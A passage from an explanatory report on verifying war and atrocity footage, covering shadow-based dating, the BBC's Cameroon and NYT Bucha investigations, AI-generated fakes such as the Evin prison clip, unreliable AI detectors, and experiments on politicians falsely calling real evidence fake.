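2. The declination is zero, so the first part of the formula disappears. That leaves cos(hour angle) = sin(60°) / cos(11°), or about 0.88.
3. The hour angle is therefore about 28°. Dividing by 15 gives 1.87 hours, or 1 hour 52 minutes.

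The picture was taken either 1 hour 52 minutes before solar noon, when the sun is highest, or 1 hour 52 minutes after it. The direction of the shadow shows which. In this example, the shadow would point roughly west-north-west in the morning, when the sun is in the east, and east-north-east in the afternoon. An investigator who has already geolocated the picture knows which way the camera was facing and can tell these directions apart. Finally, the investigator converts solar time to clock time, because solar noon rarely falls at exactly twelve.

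Small errors in measuring the shadow usually have little effect on the estimated time. If the shadow in the example were really 10% longer, the estimate would change by about ten minutes. The method is less precise close to midday, when a shadow's length hardly changes over fifteen minutes.

Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) tests the method on a photograph from Jerusalem. SunCalc, a website that does the calculations above, gave a time of 09:37, and the camera's metadata gave 09:43. The article then applies the method to a video of people watching an airstrike in Zabid, Yemen, in May 2015. One man's shadow was 1.74 times his height, which gave a time of 16:14. The ratio would have been 1.51 15 minutes earlier and 2.02 15 minutes later, so the estimate was probably within 15 minutes of the true time. Bellingcat recommends reporting a window like this instead of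 an exact minute.

These examples met conditions that much conflict footage does not. The investigator knew the place and date, the ground was flat, the lens did not badly distort the picture, and the object and its shadow lay roughly at right angles to the camera. On a cloudy day there is no shadow to measure.

If the date is unknown, investigators can reverse the calculation, using a shadow's length and direction and the latitude to find the sun's declination and so the time of year. This is less reliable because the declination changes slowly. Around an equinox it changes by only about 0.4° a day, so an error of 4° shifts the date by ten days. Around a solstice it hardly changes, and the same error can shift the date by more than a month. In Cylab's *Shadow analysis #2*, a worked example from a Belgian research laboratory, the estimated angles pointed to July or August, but the photograph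 was from March. The sun also reaches every declination between its extremes twice a year, every year, so investigators need other evidence to determine the season and the year.

### Anatomy of a Killing

A video that spread on social media in July 2018 shows men in military clothing leading two women and two young children down a dusty road. One of the women has a baby on her back. The men accuse the women of belonging to the Islamist armed group Boko Haram, blindfold their captives and shoot them. The Intercept (2018), an American news site that published the complete footage, counted 22 shots.

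Many people said the men were Cameroonian soldiers. Cameroon's communications minister called the video "fake news" and an attempt to "intoxicate the public". According to BBC News' *Cameroon soldiers jailed for killing women and children*, the government's spokesperson said that the video had been filmed in Mali and that soldiers in that part of Cameroon did not wear such uniforms. The government also said that the guns were wrong. These denials were useful to investigators because each included a claim they could check.

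Amnesty International had published a first analysis by 12 July. Its experts reported in *Cameroon* (2018) that the terraced fields, rocks and shrubs in the video matched the Mayo Tsanaga area in the country's Far North. They had also previously verified other footage of Cameroonian soldiers wearing the same mixture of uniform and casual clothes that the government had called suspicious. Amnesty said the evidence "strongly" suggested that the video was authentic, but that its date was unclear.

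BBC Africa Eye, a new BBC investigative unit, spent three months on the same video and published *Anatomy of a Killing* on 24 September. The team worked with freelance and volunteer analysts, several of whom also contributed to Bellingcat. They organised the work around where and when the killing happened and who was responsible.

The analysts began with a mountain ridge behind the soldiers in the video. Searching Google Earth for it across several countries could have taken a long time, but a source in Cameroon told them that it resembled a ridge in the north of the country. Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute, reports that the tip led them to Zelevet, a small town near the Nigerian border, where the outline of the ridge matched. They then slowed the video down and matched its buildings, trees and tracks to satellite images, which placed the killing just outside the village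 of Krawa Mafa, in Cameroon rather than Mali.

The team also used buildings to first estimate when the killing took place. Walls around one building in the video were missing from a satellite image taken in November 2014, so the killing came later. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2018) reports that another building was demolished after February 2016, which gave the team a latest date. These limits left a window of at least fifteen months.

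The soldiers' shadows narrowed this to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The sun's declination rises by about six degrees over those 16 days, so the range allows for some error in measuring the shadows. The same angles recur in September, but that is the end of the rainy season in northern Cameroon, and the road in the video is dry and dusty.

To identify the killers, the team first looked at their equipment. The rifles were Serbian-made Zastava M21s, which some Cameroonian soldiers carry, and photographs on Facebook showed soldiers in the region wearing the same camouflage. An old Channel 4 News report from Cameroon showed matching weapons and uniforms. Amnesty had misidentified the rifle as a Galil, which also derives from the Kalashnikov. It had argued that only a small part of Cameroon's army carried Galils in the area, so the mistake affected a step in its reasoning, though its conclusion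 about the army was right.

The video had sound, and the man filming used two of the soldiers' nicknames. Using Facebook searches, the BBC team named three men as the killers: Cyriaque Bityala, Barnabas Donossou and a Lance Corporal Tsanga. By then the government had changed its position. In August it had announced the arrest of seven soldiers, and all three names were on its list. The match strongly supports the BBC's findings, but the team used the list to check its results, so the identification was less independent of the government than the location and date were.

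The government's reversal came weeks before the BBC film, so the film did not cause it, as CJR points out. Amnesty's analysis and public pressure that summer may have contributed. The verification also did not persuade everyone. The Pentagon, which supported Cameroon's army, said in July that it could not confirm the video's authenticity. When The Intercept asked again after the BBC published, a spokesperson said that "nothing has changed recently".

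A military court in Yaoundé began trying the seven soldiers in August 2019. It found five of them guilty a year later, and on 21 September 2020 it sentenced four of them to ten years in prison and the fifth to two. According to *Zeleved summary execution* (2020), from the Cameroonian fact-checking site StopBlaBlaCam, the court convicted three men of murder and a captain of complicity. The three men's names match those the BBC had published, apart from differences in spelling. The soldier sentenced to two years had filmed the killing and shared the video. The court acquitted the other two soldiers because they had only watched.

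The trial took place behind closed doors, so the convictions do not prove that open-source evidence works in court. A lawyer who had seen the case file told Human Rights Watch (2020) that nobody knew "what elements the court did or did not take into account". The judges may have relied on the BBC's analysis, on confessions or on military records.

A second video from the same region had a different outcome. In August 2018 The Intercept published footage of Cameroonian troops killing about a dozen civilians, probably in the village of Achigachiya in January 2015. The US State Department said President Paul Biya had ordered investigations into all such videos, but two years later a Human Rights Watch researcher told The Intercept (2020) that the authorities had never announced one into this massacre.

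### Many cameras on one street

The Cameroon team had a single video. When several people record the same event, investigators can also check the recordings against one another.

Investigators first place recordings of the same event on a single timeline, because phones and security cameras often show the wrong time. They align two recordings by finding a sound or movement that appears in both. If a gunshot comes 4 minutes 12 seconds into one video and 1 minute 7 seconds into another, the second camera started 3 minutes 5 seconds after the first. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so investigators have to correct for distance if one camera was much further from the gun. Once they have aligned enough recordings, they can follow a person or vehicle from one camera's view to the next.

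BBC Africa Eye used this approach to investigate the 2019 massacre of protesters in Khartoum. According to GIJN (2020), a network of investigative journalists, the team pieced together 300 mobile phone videos, most of them shaky clips filmed by people running away, into evidence that a militia had killed at least 61 people.

The best-known reconstruction of this kind concerns Bucha, a town near Kyiv that Russian forces occupied in March 2022. After they withdrew, pictures showed dozens of dead civilians along Yablunska Street. Vladimir Putin called the scene "a provocation" and denied that the Russian army was involved. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, he also suggested that someone had staged the evidence.

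One part of The New York Times's eight-month Bucha investigation, published in May 2022, shows how separate recordings can support each other. On 4 March a security camera and a witness in a nearby house both filmed Russian soldiers leading away a group of captives. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *The New York Times publishes new evidence of Russian atrocities in Bucha* reports that the witness counts aloud to six and that the soldiers were holding nine people. One captive wore a bright blue hooded sweatshirt, a detail that can help investigators recognise him in other pictures.

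Neither recording shows the killing. Eight witnesses told the Times that soldiers took the men behind an office building, and that they then heard shots. *NYT releases new video evidence of executions of Ukrainians by Russian soldiers* (2022), a report by Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, describes a drone video from 5 March. It shows bodies on the ground outside the building, at 144 Yablunska Street, with two Russian soldiers beside them. Someone faking this evidence would have needed to control a security camera, a neighbour's phone, a drone and eight witnesses, although generative AI may be making the footage easier to fake.

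The full investigation followed in December. The reporters combined drone and security footage with satellite images to establish when about 40 people had died along the street, and reconstructed the killings to the minute. They concluded that Russia's 234th Air Assault Regiment was mainly responsible. The Times's account, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times* (2023), lists several independent reasons:

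- Markings on vehicles in the security footage matched vehicles from the regiment's training exercises in 2020, according to a Times journalist's thread on Upcarta.
- Uniform badges and packing slips on ammunition crates pointed to the same unit.
- Security cameras recorded radio traffic that included the call sign of the regiment's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Artyom Gorodilov.
- Soldiers had used victims' phones to call home to Russia, often within hours of killing them.

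The calls gave the strongest evidence about individuals. The reporters identified two dozen paratroopers from the regiment by tracing the phone numbers to relatives' social media profiles. Two soldiers confirmed in interviews that they had served with the regiment in Bucha.

But the Ukrainian authorities, who had an obvious interest in the outcome, supplied the database of calls from the Bucha area to Russia. The Times reduced its reliance on them by checking the numbers against phone numbers it collected from victims' families, and against leaked and official Russian data. Because the call records weren't open to everyone, readers still can't repeat this part of the work, although they can check the BBC's ridge in Cameroon.

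The Associated Press and the television programme Frontline carried out a separate reconstruction. According to PBS, they reviewed hundreds of hours of surveillance video, verified the position of each security camera and placed the events in a 3D model of the town. When two teams work separately, an error by one is more likely to be noticed. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if both had relied on the same clips and official account, and OHCHR warns investigators about such circular reporting.

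None of this led quickly to punishment. Gorodilov was promoted to colonel in April 2022, within days of the first pictures from Bucha, and Russia is not a member of the International Criminal Court.

### Recording doubt

A convincing reconstruction can hide weak reasoning, so OHCHR asks investigators to publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to state gaps or uncertainties that could affect the findings. In a good report on Nadia's video, investigators might say that the location is certain, that she filmed between 16:00 and 16:30, that the soldiers probably belong to a particular brigade, and that they do not know what happened before the recording starts.

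Giving each finding its own level of confidence helps keep a mistake in a weak finding from discrediting the strong ones. Amnesty's error about the rifle did little damage partly because its case also rested on the landscape, the clothing and the soldiers' speech. If Amnesty had relied on the rifle alone, the government could have used the mistake to dismiss the whole analysis.

Identifying people in footage needs more caution than identifying places, because a mistake can lead to a false accusation of murder. Matching a face or a way of walking takes specialist training, and OHCHR warns that untrained people can get it wrong.

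### What the work costs

The Cameroon investigation took three months and relied partly on unpaid work. Benjamin Strick, a web developer who helped produce it, told Poynter, "I do this stuff for free; I'm just a bit of a nerd." The Bucha investigation was much larger. The duPont-Columbia Awards' *Caught on Camera, Traced by Phone* credits at least 20 people, who collected 23 terabytes of video, according to the Upcarta thread.

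Much of that effort went into obtaining the recordings. Two Times reporters, Yousur Al-Hlou and Masha Froliak, spent months in Ukraine. GIJN explains that field reporters persuade witnesses to share sensitive clips and help shopkeepers start up their security cameras during blackouts. A team relying only on online posts would have missed much of the best evidence.

These projects were exceptional, and a simple check can take an hour, but most footage probably gets no serious check. *How to get started with open-source investigations*, a 2018 interview with the BBC team, puts the number of videos showing serious wrongdoing or atrocities at thousands a day worldwide. Nobody has a reliable count of the videos that investigators never examine, but a hypothetical example gives a sense of the scale. If 1,000 such videos appeared each day, and each member of a 60-person team checked two a day for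 230 working days a year, the team would get through 27,600 of the year's 365,000 videos, or less than 8%.

The videos investigators check are a biased sample. The Cameroon video spread around the world, and it had a distinctive ridge, clear shadows and audible speech. A video of a beating in a windowless cell might have none of these clues. Investigators also know some places and languages much better than others. The witnesses who are least likely to have a phone that signs footage may also be less likely to attract a team that can spend three months verifying their video.

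### What metadata would have saved

With reliable coordinates and a time in the metadata, the BBC team could have located the hillside in the Cameroon video immediately and used the ridge and shadows only as a check. The government would also have found it harder to claim that the video was filmed in Mali. But anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so the team would still have had to check it unless the phone had cryptographically signed it.

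Verifying footage can take a lot of work even when the metadata is intact. In 2004 news organisations published photographs that American soldiers had taken of themselves abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Runge (2025), in *Eine kurze Geschichte der Authentizitätsinfrastrukturen, 1994 bis 2024*, describes how the US Army gave its forensic examiner, Brent Pack, twelve CDs with thousands of pictures and asked him to work out when each incident began and ended. The metadata let investigators trace the pictures to particular cameras, but some of the cameras' clocks were still set to American time. Pack noticed this because the times did not fit the owners' shifts. He needed two months to produce a reliable timeline of 280 pictures.

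In Bucha, reporters had to align many security camera recordings by hand because some of the cameras' clocks were wrong. A signature would not have corrected those clocks. But modern phones usually set their own time, and a trusted timestamp would limit the error further, so signed recordings should make this kind of work much faster.

The hardest questions in these cases were about people, such as whether the men in the Cameroon video were soldiers and which of them fired. No metadata could have shown that. In Bucha, signing every recording would not have refuted Putin's suggestion that someone had staged the evidence, because cameras also sign footage of staged scenes. The reporters answered him with death certificates, phone calls, vehicle markings and witnesses who gave independent accounts.

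A signature on the Cameroon video would also have been unlikely to reach the BBC. A soldier filmed the killing in 2015, and the video spread on social media three years later, probably after several people had copied and compressed it. He had no reason to preserve proof of a crime that he and his colleagues had taken part in. If his phone had signed videos by default and he had kept the original, military investigators could have used it against him, but viewers would still have seen an unsigned copy.

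A signature would help most with recordings that open-source investigators can't locate or date. If a prisoner secretly films a beating in a cell with bare walls, the footage shows no ridge or shadow that investigators could use. Signed coordinates and a trusted timestamp might be the only evidence, apart from the prisoner's word, of where and when the beating happened.

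## Does that method still work when scenes can be generated?

When the BBC's analysts matched the ridge in the Cameroon video in 2018, few people could have faked a killing in front of it. A forger can now give a video generator a photograph of a real street and ask for an explosion. If an investigator matches that street to a satellite image, the match confirms the location but not that the explosion happened. Investigators can still verify footage, but a single clip proves less than it used to, so they depend more on sources that no one person could have controlled.

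### The fake video of Evin prison

On 23 June 2025, near the end of a twelve-day war, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. A six-second black-and-white clip, apparently from a security camera, showed an explosion destroying the prison gate. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted it on X. The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD published it and later removed it.

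The clip was probably AI-generated. DW's *Fact check* (2025), from Germany's international broadcaster, compared it with a photograph of the gate posted in 2023. The same tiles were missing in both, and the same shrubs were bare, although they have thick leaves in summer. GetReal, a company that analyses deepfakes, found that the photograph matched the clip's first frame. Journalists at Australia's ABC, whose report appears in NZCity's *Video of explosion at Iran's Evin Prison suspected of AI manipulation* (2025), noticed that the straight lines of a door wobbled and that the camera's label was in English. GetReal's co-founder, Hany Farid, told the ABC that the clip's quality was "too poor for proper analysis using forensics or our models".

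Geolocation would have supported the fake, because the gate is a real place that anyone can find on Google Street View. Later pictures of the damage would have supported it too, because the strikes did destroy the main entrance.

The clip's timing also made it convincing. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025), the strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, traced the clip to an X account that posted it at 12:05, during the bombing. The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath they found on X came a minute later. The account belonged to a network of more than 50 fake profiles. Other profiles in the network soon wrote that they had heard the explosions, then urged people to go to the prison and free the inmates. The researchers think an Israeli government agency or its contractor most likely ran the network,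 but they cannot prove it.

The authentic footage looked less dramatic. That day, a man in Tehran who was already in contact with WITNESS sent it a WhatsApp video of smoke over the prison, filmed from a nearby apartment. The ABC could geolocate other videos of smoke around the site. Human Rights Watch verified two videos of the ruined entrance. It also compared these and other recordings with satellite images and heat data, and interviewed 22 people. Human Rights Watch identified eight apparent impact sites but could not confirm that all were direct hits, because the early satellite images were low-resolution and workers were clearing debris by 25 June. Amnesty International's *Deliberate Israeli attack on Tehran's Evin prison must be investigated* reports a separate investigation that also found multiple strikes and extensive damage.

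Confirming that Israel hit the gate did not make the clip authentic. Alimardani and Gregory (2025), both WITNESS staff members, point out in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* that the clip depicted a clean precision strike. But Iranian authorities say the real attack killed at least 80 people, including prisoners and visiting relatives.

### What generators can imitate

The Evin clip needed only one old photograph, and newer tools can use many. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, reviewed image generators available on 1 October 2026. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and can search the web, which helps it put accurate landmarks and weather into an invented scene. In July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth, which investigators rely on for geolocation, but withdrew the generator within a day after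 misleading pictures spread. The review relies on companies' descriptions of their products, so it doesn't show how reliably the tools work.

A forger still needs pictures of the place. Thousands of photographs show central Tehran, but few show a dirt track outside a Cameroonian village. A geolocation match is therefore stronger evidence in an obscure place, if the person accused of forgery had no way to photograph it.

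Although wrong shadows can still expose a fake, correct ones are probably weaker support for a video than they were in 2018. Researchers do not appear to have published a test of whether 2026 generators can place the sun correctly for a given street and hour. A forger who animates a photograph may not need that ability, because the photograph already has shadows. Those shadows match the moment it was taken, so the forger has to find a picture from the right season and time of day. Whoever made the Evin clip used a winter picture for a June bombing. A more careful forger could check the angles on SunCalc, as investigators do.

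Several matching angles also add less support if one person could have made them all. Google says Nano Banana Pro can keep five characters consistent across different pictures. Wu and colleagues conclude that agreement between images made from the same reference pictures is weak corroboration. Matching videos are harder to generate, because walls, people and smoke must stay consistent as each camera moves. Investigators can build a 3D model from several clips and look for a doorway that changes position, but nobody seems to have published a measure of how often 2026 video generators would fail this check.

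Forgers can also invent an uploader. The profiles in the Evin network were created in 2023, so they did not look new, but they had published almost nothing before January 2025. About half used the same email domain, and most posts came from X's website, although most people use its phone app. Someone has to compare many accounts to see these patterns. Fittarelli and colleagues published their analysis almost four months after the bombing.

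Physical traces are the hardest to fake if investigators obtain the evidence themselves. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reports that BBC Verify found fabricated satellite images during the 2026 Iran war. A forger can post such an image but can't easily insert it into the satellite company's archive. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes how a journalist at the Irish broadcaster RTÉ used images released by the satellite company Vantor to find fresh damage in the same war. This works for bombing, which leaves craters and ruins, but a shooting like the one Nadia filmed may leave nothing a satellite can detect.

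### Why independent sources are harder to fake

Suppose a camera in a given position has an 80% chance of producing a clip that fits the other evidence if the shooting is real. If the shooting never happened, a forger has a 10% chance of producing one that fits equally well. A single fitting clip is then eight times as likely if the shooting is real. Three fitting clips from unconnected people are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 times as likely if the shooting is real.

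But if one forger made all three clips from the same reference pictures and one is convincing, the others probably are too. The chance of three convincing fakes is then still about 10%, compared with 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, for three real clips. Together, the clips favour a real shooting by only about five to one, less than one clip did on its own. The percentages are invented, but they show why investigators need to establish that sources are independent before counting them.

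At Evin, a forger would have had to control strangers' phones, a satellite company and the people whom Human Rights Watch interviewed. The network produced only a clip and some posts from supposed witnesses. For a few hours or days, these still fooled major newsrooms, which used the clip before anyone had done the slower checks.

Independent sources are scarcest when a government cuts off communications. During the January 2026 protests in Iran, Farhad Souzanchi, editor of the Iranian fact-checking organisation Factnameh, said in DW's *Fact check* (2026) that the videos that got out were very hard to verify because "you need to cross-match and cross-reference them". AI-generated videos also circulated. One showed a huge night-time crowd holding up phone lights, and its creator's post drew more than 60 million views. She said it was AI-generated, but many people who reposted it left that out.

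The blackout also made verification unequal. Pro-government rallies took place openly, and state media and international photo agencies covered them, so fact-checkers could authenticate those pictures more easily than protesters' videos. Trusting only what several sources confirm would have favoured the government, which had cut off the other sources.

With so little to compare, a fake that fits other reports can seem confirmed. SBS's *A massive reality check* describes how a fake video of prisoners entering Evin almost misled Niv Sadrolodabaee, a journalist at the Australian broadcaster, in 2026. The video matched what the journalist's sources had said about the mistreatment of political prisoners.

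### When detectors and chatbots call real footage fake

Conflict footage is difficult for AI detectors, which otherwise seem to offer a way around the lack of witnesses because they need only the file. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports that many detectors look for signs of manipulation in faces, so they work poorly on explosions and fires. Compression can also erase the traces that detectors look for.

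Different tools can give different answers about the same file. Lead Stories' *Video of Group in School Courtyard Does Not Show IRGC Being Bombed* (March 2026) examined a video that supposedly showed an attack on Iran's Revolutionary Guards. One detector gave an 82.6% likelihood that the clip contained AI content, while two models in another tool gave results ranging from 37.5% to 100%. The fact-checkers found better evidence in a still photograph that someone had apparently animated to make the video. In the video, the outline of a gate warped before any smoke reached it.

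The experts also disagreed about a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran, which Iranian state media circulated on 15 June 2025. Some detection tools found evidence of generative AI, and experts working with WITNESS saw physical inconsistencies. BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive signs that it was fake. The file was a recording of a monitor playing security footage, so the metadata was missing and the picture had lost quality twice. Other evidence confirmed the strike and its victims, but Alimardani and Gregory describe the video itself as unresolved.

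BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reports in *Israel-Iran-US Conflict* that Alimardani later acknowledged "many false positives", including from tools that WITNESS's own experts had used. In one false alarm, a detector flagged a video from a Georgian court case against protesters as AI-manipulated because someone had blurred parts of it and circled an important detail in red. Human experts recognised these as ordinary edits.

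Chatbots make similar mistakes that reach much larger audiences. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reports that Grok, the chatbot built into X, called a real London police video of a protest fake. The false claim drew two million views. Grok also called a deepfake image of the Bondi Beach shooting authentic.

These cases show that the errors happen, but none of the accounts gives an error rate for authentic war footage. Even a fairly accurate tool could discredit many real videos. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos. If 900 of 1,000 videos from a war are real, it will flag 90 fakes and 45 real videos, so a third of the flagged videos will be real.

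People can also imitate forensic analysis. During the 2026 war, anlen and Alimardani published an example of an image "purporting to be a heatmap analysis" of a photograph taken in Iran, in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (2026). A heatmap colours the areas that a detector flags as suspicious. It looks scientific, but a viewer can't tell from the colours whether anyone ran a detector.

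### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 for journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups who lack forensic expertise. They send suspicious files to the Force, which passes them to specialists with detection tools. According to WITNESS (2026), the Force has handled election-related cases in countries including Ghana, India, Bolivia and the United States.

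In WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), Sam Gregory says that about a third of the cases involve someone flatly denying that an event happened. This is the share of cases in which people disputed a real event, not the share of files that experts found authentic. The review of 2025 cases by Wojciak and anlen gives neither the total caseload nor the time each case took, so it is hard to judge how much of the demand the Force can meet or whether it answers before a story spreads.

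The review explains that authentic files are harder to verify because no single detail proves that a recording is genuine, whereas one impossible detail can expose a fake. If a detector finds no trace of AI, it may have missed one, or the speaker may be a human impersonator. In one case, a linguist and native Spanish speaker studied the rhythm and grammar of a supposed recording of Evo Morales, the former Bolivian president, and helped confirm that it was authentic. This kind of check requires enough genuine speech for comparison and someone who knows the language.

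*TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that some of the Force's experts declined cases because the files were too poor in quality to analyse. Detection tools could not produce a useful result for a blurry video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine.

### Real pictures that AI has sharpened

Many people use AI to sharpen blurred pictures, often without meaning to deceive anyone. The software fills in missing detail with plausible guesses. If a face in Nadia's video is only 15 pixels wide, the phone never recorded the shape of the eyes, so any eyes in a sharpened version come from the software. The sharpened picture may still show a real event, but nobody should use it to identify a soldier or a weapon.

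After a shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner on 25 April 2026, a Facebook account posted an AI-enhanced version of authentic security footage, according to *The Deepfake Watchlist* (Ahmed, 2026). The fact-checking organisations Lead Stories and PolitiFact confirmed this two and four days after the shooting, respectively. A similar picture helped people discredit the genuine videos of Alex Pretti's killing in Minneapolis.

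A detector that flags an AI-enhanced photo may be right, because AI did produce some of the pixels, but it is a mistake to conclude that the event never happened. Gregory has seen people draw this conclusion after someone enhanced an image to make it easier to understand. An attacker can also enhance a picture to provoke the same reaction, as in the reversal attacks on provenance.

Investigators can best answer this by finding the original and publishing it beside the altered version, to show which details the camera recorded and which the software added. Newsrooms can avoid the problem by enlarging a picture without AI and leaving it blurred.

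### What signatures now add

A signature is more useful to an investigator now than it would have been in 2018, because a generator can copy a street and its shadows but can't produce a valid signature from a real phone. A forger has to break the phone's security or use the phone to film a screen, and the investigator can look for evidence of either.

The gain is still greatest when there is little else to check, as with the prisoner's video from a bare cell or a lone clip from a blackout. Night scenes are a particular problem. In the BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*, Emmanuelle Saliba of GetReal said that AI clips of the June 2025 war often showed attacks at night. A signature could also settle many arguments over sharpened pictures if the person who filmed the event kept the signed original.

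Signatures add much less when an event leaves ruins and many people film it. Human Rights Watch established what happened at Evin without them, and signed recordings would mainly have saved time in placing each video. Signing would not have exposed the fake clip of the gate either, because security cameras rarely sign their footage and a missing signature would not have made an editor suspicious.

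The Borhan Street video might have been easier to resolve if the security camera had signed its footage and someone had exported the original file. Instead, someone filmed the monitor, and signing that second recording would not have helped.

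## How often is authentic evidence dismissed as fake, and does it work?

Nobody has a reliable count of how often people dismiss authentic recordings as fake. The known cases are those that a journalist or fact-checker noticed and had time to investigate. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) puts the instances in Gaza in the hundreds, but the figure seems to include AI propaganda as well as false accusations of it. About a third of the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force's cases involve someone denying a real event, but the Force sees only the files that people send it.

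There is better evidence on whether denial works. In experiments, it usually protects politicians against written reports of a scandal and sometimes against video. Real disputes over war footage are less clear-cut, because many people decide whom to believe before they look at the footage.

### Politicians who cry deepfake

For *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal over an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Most participants read a report of the remark, but in two studies some watched a clip of about ten seconds instead. In four studies, some participants then read a false denial that the researchers had written for the politician, while a control group read no response.

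The denials came in two versions. One exploited uncertainty about what is true when so much false information circulates. The researchers based this version partly on Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, who dismissed an Amnesty International report with the words "You can forge anything these days". The other blamed political opponents and called on the politician's supporters to rally.

The table shows how much each denial raised support for the politician in the two studies that used both text and video. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

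| False denial | Text, February 2021 | Video, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays on uncertainty | 0.19 | No clear effect | 0.24 | No clear effect |
| Blames opponents | 0.15 | No clear effect | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both denials worked against written reports. In the first study, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the other party became less hostile.

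Only one of the four comparisons involving video showed a gain. People may find video more convincing. The wording also differed, because a politician responding to a video had to claim that someone had made a deepfake, which is a bigger claim than saying that a report is false. Schiff and colleagues cannot say why blaming opponents worked against video in the later study. That study took place just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in 2021 to 8% in 2022.

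In the third study, which used only text, a false claim of misinformation won the politician more support than an apology did, but not significantly more than a plain denial. Some of the liar's dividend may therefore come from denial in general, not from claiming that evidence is fake. Even if a signature shows that a recording is genuine, a politician can still deny having meant what it seems to show.

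More support for a politician doesn't necessarily mean less belief in the evidence. Earlier studies, which asked a vaguer question, found no clear change in belief. But in the fifth study, which used only text, 44% of the control group believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a false denial.

### Newer tests with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested video again in early 2024, when fakes were far better. Each of 182 people in Germany watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake.

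The two politicians scored higher on leadership ability after falsely claiming that the video was a deepfake (4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale) than after apologising (3.0 each). But an apology also confirms the accusation, so part of this gap is the damage done by confessing. In an exploratory analysis, greater suspicion of the video accounted for only about a sixth of the effect (0.20 of 1.22 points).

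Suspicion was high even without the lie. People who had just read one politician's apology gave the genuine clip an average of 4.1 on a scale of technical manipulation, where 4 meant "undecided" and higher numbers meant "manipulated".

Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested the effect of an accusation from a third party, which is closer to what happens to conflict footage. They showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video of the European politician Frans Timmermans promoting climate policy. Some also read a fake fact-check, which either called the video a deepfake or said its claims were inaccurate.

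Both accusations made the video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, but it did about as much damage. Support for the policy didn't change. In the first round, the fake fact-checks did the most damage among people who considered climate change urgent, so the effect was not just a matter of opponents finding an excuse to reject the message.

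Together, these results make the early finding on video less reassuring. All the fieldwork predates the AI generators of 2026, and none of it used footage of violence. Viewers of Nadia's video would know nothing about the soldiers or about her, so they might rely even more on whoever first told them it was fake.

### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Alimardani and Rigot attribute the strike to the United States. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. EBU reports that European broadcasters jointly located the school using satellite images and the Farsi signs on two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings. According to DW, verified videos confirmed the destruction.

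On 2 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. Reuters published it the same day and credited Iranian sources.

Two incompatible accusations followed. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called the photograph AI-generated. In India, a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party had shared it, and the lawyer and pro-government influencer Shashank Shekhar Jha replied on 3 March that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His post received more than 600,000 views. The next day he said the same about another photograph of the site.

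The Indian fact-checking site Alt News traced the first picture to Araghchi and Reuters, found four photographs of the burial site that Iran's embassy in India had posted, and matched one of them to the Minab cemetery on Google Maps. Its check discusses Jha's second post, so the check appeared on 4 March at the earliest, at least a day after the first accusation.

The match rules out Indonesia as the location, but it doesn't rule out AI generation, as the Evin clip had shown. All the photographs in the check came from Iranian sources. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS says in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that fact-checkers and other investigators later confirmed the images were authentic. She says the accusers had used no forensic method and relied on impressions such as "the lighting is too good" and "it looks like a performance".

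The accusers did have some reason to be suspicious, because fakes of the same tragedy were circulating:

- Lead Stories' *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral* (2026) examined a picture that spread on X on 3 March and found signs of AI. The account it came from later disclosed that it had used AI.
- A forensic expert told Full Fact that a widely shared picture of the burial was AI-generated. It did not match the photographs of the graves.
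- Iran's embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, which Google's SynthID detector identified as the work of Google's AI.

*How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) reported later that month that AI-generated pictures from a news agency called SalamPix had also fooled international outlets, including DW.

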